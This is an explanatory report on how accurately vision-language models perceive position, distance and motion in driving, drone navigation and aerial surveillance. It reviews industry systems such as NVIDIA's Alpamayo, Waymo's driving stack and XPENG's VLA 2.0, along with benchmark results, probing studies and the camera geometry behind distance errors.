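# How far vision-language models can be trusted to perceive space in driving, drone flight and aerial surveillance

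## What do vision-language models do in cars and drones?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and produces text. The text may be a description, an answer to a question, or numbers such as the coordinates of a box around a pedestrian. Chatbots that accept photographs run on VLMs. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output movements, such as a vehicle's path over the next few seconds. Carmakers, robotaxi companies and drone researchers are now building both kinds of model into cars and drones.

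All of this depends on spatial perception, the ability to judge from images where things are, how far away and how large they are, how they move and how they relate to one another. This is a different skill from recognition, because a model can correctly identify a cyclist and still place her in the wrong lane.

### From a camera frame to an answer

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on a vision-language-action (VLA) model for driving, gives the sizes for a single frame. A vision encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into numbers, divides an image 448 pixels wide and 280 high into 640 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It converts each patch into a list of numbers that describes its contents, then merges neighbouring lists until 160 remain. Each of these is a token, the unit in which a language model takes in all its input, including words. One token therefore covers a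 square of 28 by 28 pixels, and a distant pedestrian may fill only a corner of it.

A connecting network converts the image tokens into the same form as word tokens. The language model then processes the image together with a question such as "How far away is the white van?". It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It produces object names, distances such as "twenty metres" and bounding boxes, written as text coordinates, all in this way. No step measures distance, so the model has to infer depth from patterns in its training data, such as how large vans usually look.

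Real vehicles carry six to ten cameras, and each one adds to the token count. At 160 tokens an image, seven cameras with four frames each produce 4,480 tokens, and every token takes computing time. NVIDIA therefore describes ways to represent the images with fewer tokens. One merges all the cameras into a fixed three-dimensional grid and needs 288 tokens for each moment, or about 41 per image in a seven-camera car. Designers give up some visual detail for this speed, and how much they can give up depends on the task.

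*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), gives the general design as a = H(F(x)), where the VLM, F, processes the inputs x and a "head", H, turns the result into an action a. The head may write the action as text, which is a poor way to represent a path, or calculate steering and speed values directly. It may also score a set of ready-made paths and choose one, or start from random noise and refine it step by step into a path, a method called diffusion.

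### How a conventional system does it

A conventional driving system splits the work among separate programs. Suppose a pedestrian is near a crossing. Lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses, returns a cloud of points with measured positions. A detector groups some of the points into a box and labels it. A tracker links the box to the one from a moment earlier and calculates a speed, and a prediction module estimates where the pedestrian will be in two seconds. The planner receives something like "pedestrian, 18 metres ahead, 1 metre right of the lane, walking left at 1.3 metres per second" and uses those numbers to choose a path.

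Much of this chain also consists of neural networks, and it makes mistakes too. But its distances come from physical measurements, and an engineer can check each number along the way. According to Hu and colleagues, its drawbacks are that people have to design the interfaces and rules by hand, that these often fail in unusual scenes, and that errors in the detector pass down to the planner. A generation of end-to-end networks came between the conventional stack and the VLA, which map camera images straight to a path without using language. They removed the handmade interfaces, but they are hard to inspect and fragile in situations rare in their training data.

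### Alpamayo as an example

NVIDIA's Alpamayo family shows how the parts fit together. The first model, Alpamayo 1 (formerly Alpamayo-R1), has 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. NVIDIA released the largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, on 4 August 2026. Its model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026), describes a 32-billion-parameter VLM, the "reasoner", joined to an action module of about 2 billion parameters. The model takes video from up to seven cameras, a record of the car's recent motion, and text such as a navigation instruction, but it does not use lidar or radar.

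The reasoner first writes a short explanation, which NVIDIA calls a Chain-of-Causation trace, linking what is in the scene to a driving decision. It can also name a manoeuvre ("yield", "change lanes"), answer questions about the scene, and mark with a box the part of the image that an answer refers to. The action module uses the reasoner's internal numbers to produce 64 waypoints for the next 6.4 seconds, one every tenth of a second.

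In the *Alpamayo-R1* report, NVIDIA's engineers had the model predict acceleration and curvature and calculated those waypoints from them, because training on raw positions suffered from sensor noise. In each 0.1-second step, the new speed is the old speed plus acceleration times 0.1 seconds, and the heading turns by the curvature times the distance covered. A car at a steady 10 metres per second on a bend of 50 metres' radius covers one metre in a step and turns by 0.02 radians, a little over one degree. The method rules out sideways jumps and other movements that no car could make, but a drivable path can still lead into a parked van if the model has misjudged where the van is.

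### Which jobs VLMs have, and which are commercial

The most demanding job is driving the car directly, and one carmaker sells a system that does this. XPENG (2026), a Chinese manufacturer of electric cars, presented its VLA 2.0 system in March and stated in the same release that it "remains a supervised intelligent driving system". The industry calls this Level 2, which means the system steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road and is responsible for the result. In June XPENG (2026) reported that the system had entered mass production, and that in the first month assisted driving made up over half of the distance driven. This company figure shows how much the system was used but doesn't measure its accuracy.

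Level 4 means driving without human supervision, but only in the places, weather, speeds and traffic the system is approved for. So far, XPENG has obtained a demonstration licence for Level 4 robotaxis in Guangzhou, which it says was granted on 26 October (XPENG, 2026).

Although VLA stands for vision-language-action, XPENG says that VLA 2.0 goes from vision to action without translating the scene into language. It does take human commands as an input. A test that scores written answers therefore bears on it only indirectly. Other designs that drive the car directly are research projects. One is EMMA, from the robotaxi company Waymo, which Vanhoucke presented in a 2025 talk, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*. EMMA is built on Google's Gemini and turns camera images and a written command such as "turn left" into waypoints.

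Waymo's commercial service gives the VLM a smaller part. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower "Driving VLM" that interprets the meaning of camera images. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path, and a separate layer checks that path before the car follows it. The full-size models are too big for a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones with the same structure to run on board. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls the VLM's contribution "hints" and says it uses this arrangement because VLMs are too slow for real-time control and "lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own". Waymo acknowledges these limits even though it uses VLMs and has reason to speak well of them. It gives no figure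 in either post for how often a hint changes what the car does.

NVIDIA, however, reports that Alpamayo-R1 ran in a test car with a delay of 99 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.4 metres. This shows that a smaller vision-language-action model (VLA) can respond quickly enough for driving, at least in a road test, but it doesn't address the complaint about spatial awareness.

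Researchers have proposed several other ways for a slow model to guide a fast one. *SWIFT* (2026) contrasts DriveVLM-Dual, which passes down a rough path at a low rate, with AsyncDriver, which passes down guidance in language. Any such guidance is out of date when it arrives because the car has moved. In *SWIFT*'s own design, the slow branch predicts far enough ahead to cover both the wait between updates and the measured delay.

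NVIDIA intends Alpamayo 2 Super mainly for use outside the car. Its overview of the family describes the models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes" (NVIDIA, 2026). In NVIDIA's test, the model used more than 70 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor, more than the 64 gigabytes in the company's in-car computer. Developers run the large model over recorded drives and train a small one to imitate its outputs, which is called distillation. They can also use the large model to label clips, find unusual ones, or grade the paths that a smaller model proposes. Waymo already uses large models in this way to train and evaluate its own driving system. People have time to look for the large model's errors before they affect a car's steering, but any they miss go into the training of the model that steers the car.

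It is unclear whether anyone yet drives a car with a distilled Alpamayo model in it. In January, *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars will debut* (Kundu, 2026) reported from the CES trade show that the new Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first car with one. In its August overview, NVIDIA lists Mercedes as a partner for its wider driving platform but not for Alpamayo, warns against treating downloads as deployment, and expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027. Mercedes and NVIDIA extended their partnership in October. According to Finance.ua's *Mercedes та Nvidia створять ШІ для безпілотних авто*, a Ukrainian news report, the plan includes Alpamayo software, but Mercedes has given no date for production cars.

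VLMs can also answer a person's questions. One of Vanhoucke's slides shows a model answering a driver who asks whether he may park at a certain spot at four on a Wednesday. NVIDIA offers developers the same ability for searching recorded drives and explaining the car's behaviour to passengers. These are demonstrations and available features, and they don't show that a commercial operator relies on the answers.

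Work on drone navigation is mostly research. In *vision-language navigation*, an operator describes a route or a goal in words and the drone finds its way using its camera images. *FSD-VLN* (2026) applies the division into a fast and a slow system to long flights of this kind. XPENG says it is also applying the model behind VLA 2.0 to flying vehicles, but has not said what the model does in them. In aerial surveillance, the model goes through footage and picks out what a human analyst should look at. The NVIDIA, Waymo and XPENG documents are about driving and don't establish the commercial status of surveillance use. NVIDIA's licence for its public driving datasets forbids surveillance.

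### The case for using them

The makers' main argument is that VLMs may cope better with rare situations. Engineers cannot write a rule for everything that may turn up on a road, and a network that learns by imitating drivers has few examples of the strangest events, which are often the dangerous ones. A VLM has learned from a far wider range of images and text than any record of driving contains, so it may make sense of a scene that no driving rule or example covers. NVIDIA names construction zones, partly hidden pedestrians and unusual right-of-way as cases that require more than matching a common pattern. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a bolder claim in Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*: "Alpamayo is the moment cars begin to safely reason, not just drive."

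In the clearest example, from Waymo, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is free. Based on geometry alone, the car could drive past, but the VLM adds the information that a burning vehicle is a reason to turn around or take another route. This is a good argument for using a VLM as an adviser, but a weaker one for using it as the only source of positions, because the other sensors had already located everything. With a half-hidden pedestrian, by contrast, the car needs to determine both what the shape is and how far away it is.

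NVIDIA also says a written explanation lets engineers see why the car did something, and whether a failure began in perception, in reasoning or in the choice of path. That holds only if the explanation matches what the model does. *Alpamayo-R1* shows examples from earlier datasets in which the written reasons were vague or contradicted the car's behaviour. NVIDIA built its own training data and added a further round of training to make the model's explanations match its driving.

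Outsiders and rivals are more cautious. The French engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur says these functions still need to be tested on board in real conditions and proven robust in unpredictable traffic and bad weather. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, objects to relying on a single end-to-end system. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), he says that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", meaning they produce false statements with no basis in the input. He is talking about competitors, but that doesn't affect whether his objection is valid.

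### What trusting one would mean

From here on, trustworthiness means the degree to which evidence supports relying on a system for a stated task under stated conditions. It therefore describes a particular use of a model, not the model itself. Evidence that justifies letting a VLM sort recorded clips, with people checking a sample, would not justify letting it brake a car in fog. Evidence also does not automatically carry over between small open models that anyone can download, frontier general-purpose models such as Gemini, and models trained for driving such as Alpamayo.

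Most of the evidence comes from open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test runs the model on recorded data, so its output does not affect what happens next. The tester compares the model's proposed path with the one the human driver took, or its answer with the correct one. In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on a real road, the model's actions affect what its cameras record next. In NVIDIA's example of a lane change, the car in the next lane follows its recorded track in an open-loop replay, whatever the model does, but can brake or swerve in a closed-loop simulator with reactive traffic. Small errors can also build up in a closed loop, because once the car has drifted half a metre, the model has to make its next decision from the wrong position. A question about a still photograph is also an open-loop test, and a particularly simple one because nothing in the scene moves.

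## How accurately do they judge position, distance and motion on the road?

A camera records the direction that light comes from, but not how far the light has travelled. A small object close by can therefore look the same as a large one far away. For an ideal camera without lens distortion, called a pinhole camera, the relation is:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height / distance

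The focal length measures how strongly the camera magnifies. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away appears 1,200 × 1.7 / 40 = 51 pixels tall in the image. A child 1.2 metres tall and 28 metres away also appears about 51 pixels tall. To tell them apart, the model has to recognise that one is a child or use some other clue in the picture.

Distance equals focal length × real height / height in pixels, so a percentage error in any of the three causes an error of about the same percentage in the distance. If the model estimates that the 51-pixel pedestrian is 46 pixels tall, about 10% too short, the distance comes out as 44 metres instead of 40. If it estimates 56 pixels, the distance comes out as 36 metres.

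Many systems also shrink the image to save computing time. Reducing the width from 1,600 pixels to 384 leaves the pedestrian 12 pixels tall, shorter than one of Alpamayo-R1's 14-pixel patches. At that size, a one-pixel error changes her estimated distance by three metres or more.

The point where a person's feet touch the road is another clue to their distance. If the road is flat and the camera is 1.5 metres above it, the feet appear 45 pixels below the horizon at 40 metres and 41 pixels below it at 44 metres, however tall the person is. This clue fails on a slope or when a parked car hides the feet.

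### Where the correct answers come from

Researchers score a model's answers against the true positions, which most of them take from lidar. The most widely used source is nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, a lidar and five radars. It comes with a three-dimensional box around each vehicle, pedestrian and traffic cone, updated twice a second. A program can calculate from these boxes how far apart two objects are and which is further left. Each object keeps the same identity number over time, so the program can also work out whether a car has stopped or is overtaking. Maps supply the road layout.

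The program then fills in a question template. In a typical template, from *OmniSpace* (2026), the model must give the distance from the car to an object marked with a blue box, as a single number in metres.

*NuScenes-SpatialQA* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2025) contains about 3.5 million questions generated in this way. It covers only objects that were fully visible and reasonably large in the image, so its scores leave out many hard cases. *SURDS*, with 9,250 test questions, also draws on nuScenes. Benchmarks built on nuScenes share footage from the same two cities, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

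*ScenePilot-4K* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, with 3,847 hours of driving videos from YouTube and Bilibili covering 63 countries and regions. The videos have no lidar data, so the researchers estimated positions with VGGT, a neural network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from images, and converted its output to metres. They checked the method against other datasets and deleted annotations that failed their checks, but a high score still means that a model agrees with VGGT's estimates.

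A respectable average score on DriveMLLM, a 2024 benchmark, could also hide distance errors that drivers would find unacceptable. The benchmark scores a distance answer as 1 / (1 + 0.05 × error in metres), according to *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026), so an answer that is 20 metres off still earns half the marks.

### Left, right, in front and behind

The easiest spatial questions are only about relations between objects, such as which is larger or which is in front. Tian and colleagues tested six open models from 2023 to early 2025 on such questions, and the models averaged between 51% and 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. No model scored above 51% on whether one object was in front of or behind another. They did better at comparing sizes. The best model, SpatialRGPT, which had extra spatial training, picked the larger of two objects 72% of the time, though a model can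 answer many such questions just by knowing, for example, that buses are bigger than bicycles.

*DriveSpatial* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives newer models a harder test. Its 15,670 questions cover 20 tasks and come from five driving datasets, including one recorded from trucks. Questions about how two objects relate use pairs that never appear in the same camera image, so the model has to combine views. People spent about 160 hours checking every question. About 77% of the generated questions passed unchanged, and the researchers revised or discarded the rest.

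The evaluation covered 15 models. People and GPT-5 answered the same subset of 1,000 questions, while Qwen3-VL 8B, the best of the small open models, answered the full set.

| | Layout of the scene | Relations across cameras | Events over time | Error on numerical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.2% | 85.6% | 89.0% | 10.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% | 62.5% | 57.7% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 42.8% | 50.6% | 47.7% | 14.3 |
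| Always the commonest answer | 32.9% | 33.9% | 30.5% | – |
| Random choice | 25.4% | 28.2% | 25.4% | – |

On average, GPT-5 scored well above chance and well below people, but its scores varied widely between tasks. It scored 80% on judging the direction of one object from another, against 97% for people. When it had to imagine the scene from a viewpoint other than the car's own, it scored 45%, against 85% for people. It scored only 50% on putting the cameras in their correct order around the car, which people did almost perfectly. Vo and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in combining the separate views into one layout. A driving system with a fixed set of cameras could be told their order, so the ordering failure may matter less in a car than in the benchmark.

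Models newer than GPT-5 are better at directions, at least off the road. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tests models that choose where to look next in a scene. When the researchers instead took the models along a route that showed all the necessary evidence, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the wrong direction 3% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 4% of the time. Several small open models did hardly better than random guessing, which would be wrong 75% of the time. It is not known how well the two leading models would do in traffic, with small and fast-moving objects.

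### Distance in metres

The models make much larger errors when asked for a number. Tian and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within 25% of the true value, so for an object 40 metres away, any answer from 30 to 50 metres would count. When estimating the distance between two objects, the six models were correct by this standard 6% to 14% of the time, and their average errors ranged from 15 to 34 metres.

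Some of the same models estimated the size of objects well. LLaVA-v1.6 got 84% of heights and 81% of lengths within the 25% band, but only 13% of distances. Most cars are four to five metres long, so a model can estimate length well without measuring anything in the picture. Distance varies from scene to scene, so a model has to judge it from the picture.

Frontier models have improved a great deal. In *Seeking in Space*, Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol estimated about 70% of distances to within 25% of the true value, rising to 84% and 89% on the route with all the evidence. The typical answer was too short in 20 of the 23 models. For the two leaders, it stayed about 5% short even with every useful view supplied, so the researchers attribute the bias to the conversion into metres.

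Human accuracy is a poor standard for judging a VLM's distance estimates. In *DriveSpatial*, people's error on numerical questions was about the same as GPT-5's. That figure combines distances with counts of objects, so it isn't an error in metres, but it suggests that people are also poor at estimating distances in numbers. Human drivers manage because they rarely need the number and instead judge whether a gap is closing, correcting themselves continuously. But a planner that calculates a braking point from a VLM's estimate of "18 metres" needs that estimate to be accurate.

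Vo and colleagues gave three models a correct top-down map of the scene, drawn from the dataset's own annotations. Qwen3-VL improved from 47.7% to 54.5% on events over time and from 50.6% to 52.2% on relations, but its numerical error rounded to 14.3 both with and without the map. The other two models improved by less than one point on numbers. A map drawn as a picture evidently helps models with the arrangement of a scene, but they still have trouble reading exact quantities from it.

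Part of the trouble may be that these models work in words. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning methods for driving, notes that language can describe a spatial relation without preserving its measurements. "The van is ahead on the right" is true whether the van is 10 metres away or 50. Ordinary language-model training also ignores how far off a wrong number is. If the correct next token is "20", then "21" counts as just as wrong as "90".

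Measuring the distance with another sensor avoids these problems. In *Offline Vision-Language Navigation with Geometric Goal Localization for Outdoor Environments* (2026), a system that combined a VLM with lidar had an average error of 0.20 metres, while an earlier method that estimated distance from images was off by 2.05 metres. The test covered only four kinds of object at four distances and compared the system with only one visual method. Still, a tenfold difference is unsurprising when a laser directly measures a distance that would otherwise be inferred from apparent size.

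### Speed and changes over time

Speed is harder to judge than distance because it depends on two distances and the time between them. Suppose a model estimates the distance to a stationary car 40 metres away twice, half a second apart. If the first estimate is 10% too long and the second 10% too short, the car seems to have come eight metres closer, at 16 metres per second, or nearly 60 kilometres an hour. A consistent error does much less harm. If both estimates are 10% short, the calculated speed is also only 10% off. Consistency therefore matters more than exactness when judging speed, and an average distance error doesn't measure consistency.

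The published results do not show whether a VLM can judge another vehicle's speed, for example whether a van is approaching at 50 kilometres an hour or 30. NuScenes-SpatialQA tests models on single moments. DriveSpatial includes questions about events over time, but they are multiple-choice and do not require a speed in metres per second. Wang and colleagues score the path a model proposes for its own car, which is a different skill from estimating another vehicle's speed.

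GPT-5 did worse than people on the multiple-choice questions. It scored 68% on what another road user was doing, such as stopping or turning, while people scored 96%. On objects that disappear from view, it scored 49% and people scored 91%. Questions about objects hidden behind others were hard for people too, who scored 63% to GPT-5's 52%. Low scores on those questions may be due as much to how little is visible in the images as to any weakness in the model.

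### Is the information lost in the encoder or the language model?

A model may answer wrongly because its vision encoder never captured the relevant detail, or because its language model received the detail and failed to use it. To find out which, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, looked inside models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. They chose this size because it is small enough for a vehicle's computer.

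The researchers used the CARLA driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was present or whether a truck's left or right indicator was lit. They repeated each set at distances from 5 to 50 metres. They then recorded the numbers inside each layer of the model and trained linear probes on them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and picks an answer. If it can tell which indicator is lit using one layer's numbers, that layer holds the information in an easily usable form. The researchers trained each probe on some simulated towns and tested it on another.

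The scores are corrected for guessing with the formula (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). A probe that is right 75% of the time on a two-way choice scores 50%, and pure guessing scores zero.

The encoders detected pedestrians almost perfectly up to about 20 metres, but did worse at 30 to 50 metres. The language model recovered some of the loss, probably because its input also included the question, which indicated what to look for. In Ovis2.5, the corrected score for a pedestrian at 50 metres rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model.

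Finer details were lost at shorter distances. When the truck was close, the probes found almost no direct sign in the encoder of which indicator was lit, but they found it in the middle layers of the language model, where scores jumped from roughly 10% to 90%. The encoder had kept the rough layout of the image, and the language model derived left and right from it. From 20 metres onwards, the encoder kept too little for this to work. The direction a pedestrian was facing was harder still to determine. Even at 5 metres, where some encoders retained enough information to tell, the language models did not turn it into a usable answer.

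Models sometimes also answered wrongly when the information was still present in their last layer. InternVL3.5 did little better than chance at identifying which indicator was lit on a truck 5 metres away, although a probe on its last layer was nearly always right. The researchers call this a cognitive failure, to distinguish it from a perceptual failure, in which the information never arrives in usable form. They cite a 2025 study by Stephanie Fu and colleagues, which found that VLMs did worse than their own encoders on several visual tasks even though the information had reached the language model.

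The bottleneck depends on the object's distance and on the question asked. For distant objects, the encoder is the main problem, and a better language model can only partly compensate. For close objects, the remedy may be to train the model to better connect what the encoder captures to words.

A probe can also detect a pattern that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers added the probe's weights to the model's internal numbers while it described a picture. One model then described the right indicator as lit instead of the left, while its description of the rest of the scene stayed mostly the same. This worked for presence, number and side of the road, but not for the direction someone was facing. The probes for presence were also 82% to 98% accurate on real nuScenes photographs, though only for pedestrians about 5 metres away.

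The study is narrower than its title might suggest. Its probes covered presence, number, side and orientation, but not distance in metres. The results also come from simulated images and very small models, so they can't explain why a frontier model estimates an object's distance as 38 metres instead of 40.

### Do larger models or spatial training close the gap?

Tian and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA-v1.6 with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters and found that the larger ones judged relations better but measured worse. Accuracy on relations rose from 50% to 55% and then 61%, while the share of measurements within the 25% band fell from 34% to 27% and then 20%. Asking models to reason step by step before answering lowered the reasoning scores of four of the five models Tian and colleagues tried, and Vo and colleagues found a small drop in average scores for all three of theirs. *Seeking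 in Space* shows that the newest large models can measure better than this, but their makers changed much more than the size, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone.

Training on driving data has a larger effect when the test resembles the training. Wang and colleagues scored models from 0 to 100 on several kinds of spatial question. GPT-5 scored 58 on the distance from the car to an object and 26 on its direction. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 88 and 74 after training on the researchers' own data, and also beat the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by a wide margin. The training and test videos were different, but both sets were annotated the same way, with reference positions from VGGT, so some of the gain may come from learning VGGT's biases.

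On an unfamiliar benchmark, specialist models lose this advantage. In *DriveSpatial*, RoboTron-Drive, which was trained for driving, and Ego3D, which was built for spatial questions across several cameras, scored 23 and 26 overall. A baseline that always chose the most common answer scored 32. The overall score puts the models at a slight disadvantage because it subtracts numerical error, and the baseline has none to subtract. On accuracy alone they average 28 and 32, still no better than the baseline and well below the general-purpose Qwen3-VL 8B at 47. In the probing study, models with extra spatial or driving training lost the same information in roughly the same places as models without it.

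*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) has the most encouraging result for distance. Training the model for driving cut its error on Ego3D-Bench, another multi-camera benchmark, by 41%, to 7.78 metres. This is a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. The developers think the model learned to use things with a predictable size or spacing, such as lane markings, streetlights and rows of parked cars, and they don't claim that it learned precise geometry. Human drivers use such clues too, and they work well on an ordinary city street. Relying on them could produce a confident but wrong answer on an unmarked road at night, or in a country that spaces its lane markings differently.

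## How accurately do they judge a scene from the air?

A drone's camera changes height and angle during flight, while a car's stays roughly fixed. The drone may be 10 metres up and then 100 metres up a minute later, and its camera may point towards the horizon or straight down. Each change alters how large things look and which sides of them are visible.

### What height does to the picture

For a camera pointing straight down at flat ground, the width of ground that one pixel covers follows from the same pinhole geometry as on the road:

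ground covered by one pixel = altitude × pixel size / focal length

Ground resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Suppose a drone at 100 metres has a camera chip with light-sensitive cells 2.4 micrometres wide and a lens with a focal length of 8.8 millimetres. One pixel then covers 100 × 0.0000024 / 0.0088 = 0.027 metres, or 2.7 centimetres, and a person 0.5 metres wide spans 18 pixels. If the system shrinks the image fourfold in each direction, the person spans fewer than five pixels, about a third of the width of one of Alpamayo-R1's image patches. From directly overhead, only the person's head and shoulders are visible.

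Tilting the camera away from vertical lengthens the line of sight to the ground. With the camera 30 degrees below the horizontal, the ground at the centre of the picture is 200 metres away. A pixel there covers 5.5 centimetres from side to side and almost 11 centimetres along the viewing direction. The ground near the bottom of the picture is closer, so the scale varies within a single image.

Telling a small, close object from a large, distant one is also harder from the air. On the road, the horizon and the camera's fixed height help. An overhead picture has no horizon, and "above" only means closer to the top edge of the image. A drone's instruments record its height and camera angle, so a designer could give the model those numbers. A benchmark may leave them out to test what the model can tell from the picture alone.

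### Testing on new photographs

Developers train models on huge collections of internet images, which may include a benchmark's pictures and published answers, so a good score may come partly from memory. In *RSLiveBench-UAV*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by taking new photographs. They plan to keep four scenes in the test and replace the oldest each month. Every image in a new scene must be more recent than the benchmark's previous release. They keep a scene's answers secret until it has left the test and at least four months have passed since it entered.

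A model finished before a flight cannot have trained on the pictures from it. So far, though, Zhou and colleagues have only simulated the monthly replacement of scenes, using ones they had already collected. The scores across models and tasks had an average correlation of 0.92 between groups of four scenes with no scene in common, and 0.74 between single scenes. Part of this agreement arises because some tasks are hard whatever the scene, but it suggests that replacing the scenes would not change the results much.

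The published results cover ten scenes, 35,491 questions, 17 tasks and 30 models. Nearly all the questions about objects concern vehicles. Software matches pictures of the same vehicle taken from different heights and directions, and people check the matches and identify the make and model. The researchers then look up the vehicle's dimensions on car websites.

The tasks fall into four groups. The two-dimensional group includes counting vehicles, finding one in the picture and judging which way it points. The three-dimensional group covers vehicle size and distance, and the cross-view group covers matching vehicles between pictures. The fourth group, called "reasoning", covers working out where and when the picture was taken.

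| | Type | Overall | 2D | 3D | Cross-view | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | Frontier | 59.88 | 54.17 | 77.46 | 69.07 | 38.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | Frontier | 59.13 | 54.27 | 76.66 | 66.97 | 38.61 |
| ACE-Brain-0.6-9B | Embodied | 43.29 | 33.96 | 69.52 | 55.97 | 13.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Small general-purpose | 36.08 | 40.20 | 69.31 | 15.69 | 19.10 |
| GeoChat-7B | Remote-sensing | 8.31 | 8.63 | 7.15 | 7.64 | 9.82 |

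Embodied models are trained for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Remote-sensing models are trained on satellite and aerial pictures.

### What a score of 59.88 means

GPT-6 Astra's 60% score includes partial credit for many answers, so it is not the share of questions the model answered correctly. For counts and vehicle dimensions, the scoring program checks whether the error is within 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50% of the true value, and gives 10 points for each of the ten limits met. If a picture shows 20 cars and the model counts 17, the error is 15%, so the answer meets all but the two strictest limits and earns 80 points.

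Angle answers are checked against three error limits, 5, 10 and 15 degrees, so an answer that is 12 degrees off earns a third of the marks. Naming a car's make but not its model earns half. A predicted box earns full marks if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together, and nothing otherwise. The program averages the task scores within each group and then averages the four groups, so each group counts equally however many questions it contains.

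Astra's scores of 97 for the length and width of vehicles and 95 for their height raise its three-dimensional average. As in driving scenes, a model can do well on these tasks by knowing what cars usually measure. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 89 for vehicle height but only 4 for distance from the camera. Astra scored much higher for distance, at 71, but only 46 for marking the nearest and farthest vehicles, where the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 52.

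Astra's reasoning score understates how useful it would be on a drone, because two of the four tasks hardly matter in flight. They ask for the picture's latitude and longitude and the hour of day, which a drone can get from its satellite receiver and clock. Astra scored 25 and 10 on these. On the other two, it scored 67 for the camera's height and tilt and 53 for working out the drone's direction as seen from a particular vehicle. The same averaging gives about 69 for Astra and 47 for ACE-Brain if we leave out the place, the hour and the two tasks on makes and models.

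The low-effort setting also limits how much the model reasons before it answers. On a smaller set of questions about the drone's direction from a vehicle, Astra's score rose from 57 at low effort to 77 at maximum effort. But more reasoning takes more time, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second moves another 10 metres during each extra second.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the results of 12 models by height and camera angle. Ten of the 12 scored lower on views from above 80 metres than on views from below 40. All 12 scored lower looking straight down than at 30 degrees below the horizontal. Astra's score fell 16 points from the lowest height band to the highest, and 12 points from the slanted view to the vertical one. Lower, more slanted views look more like ordinary photographs, which may be why the models handle them better.

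These losses are averages over eight tasks, including identifying a car's make and the hour of day, so they don't measure how much worse distance estimates become with height. The mix of questions also changes with height, with 56 questions about the nearest and farthest vehicles as seen from below 40 metres but only nine from above 80.

### Matching views and judging motion

When a drone circles a building or two drones share a search, the system has to recognize the same objects in different images. *SpatialUAV* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,331 questions on low-altitude images and videos from five existing collections.

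To remove questions that a model could answer from the wording alone, the researchers first gave the text without the pictures to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-27B, and deleted any question that either model got right. This also removes some good questions because of lucky guesses. If a question has four options and both models guess independently, the chance that at least one is right is 44%. The filter may also put Qwen3.6-27B at a disadvantage, because it later took the test without the questions it had answered correctly without the pictures.

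People scored 89.0% on a random fifth of the questions. GPT-5.4, the best model, scored 50.2% on the same questions, a gap of about 39 percentage points. It scored 56.7% on the full set, and the model scores below are also for the full set.

| Task | People | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose another drone's picture of the same scene | 99.5 | 92.6 | 61.9 |
| Find a given object in the other picture | 85.6 | 28.8 | 9.0 |
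| List the regions that two pictures share | 92.9 | 32.8 | 24.7 |
| Work out how the camera turned and moved | 40.2 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Say which marked region is closer or farther | 97.6 | 53.6 | 69.7 |
| Describe the drone's own movement in a video | 89.1 | 66.6 | 50.5 |

GPT-5.4 could usually tell that two pictures showed the same scene, but had trouble finding the same object in both. That would be a serious weakness in a search, where the second drone has to find the right person or vehicle as well as the right street. Its exact accuracy at finding objects is uncertain, because it scored 28.8% overall but only 4.8% on the sample of questions that people also answered. Chance in the sampling is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

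Working out the camera's movement is hard for people too. An answer that includes a distance counts as correct only if the angle is within 10 degrees and the distance within 10 metres. In one example, the camera had turned 180 degrees and moved 67.5 metres. A person answered 180 degrees and 75 metres, which passed. GPT-5.4 answered 174 degrees and 39 metres, which failed because the distance was 28.5 metres too short, although the angle was within the limit.

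The motion score of 66.6 needs more caution because it measures similarity, not the percentage of correct descriptions. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, rates how closely each description matches the reference. The task is also about the drone's own movement, so neither it nor the road benchmarks show whether a model can judge the speed of a car below.

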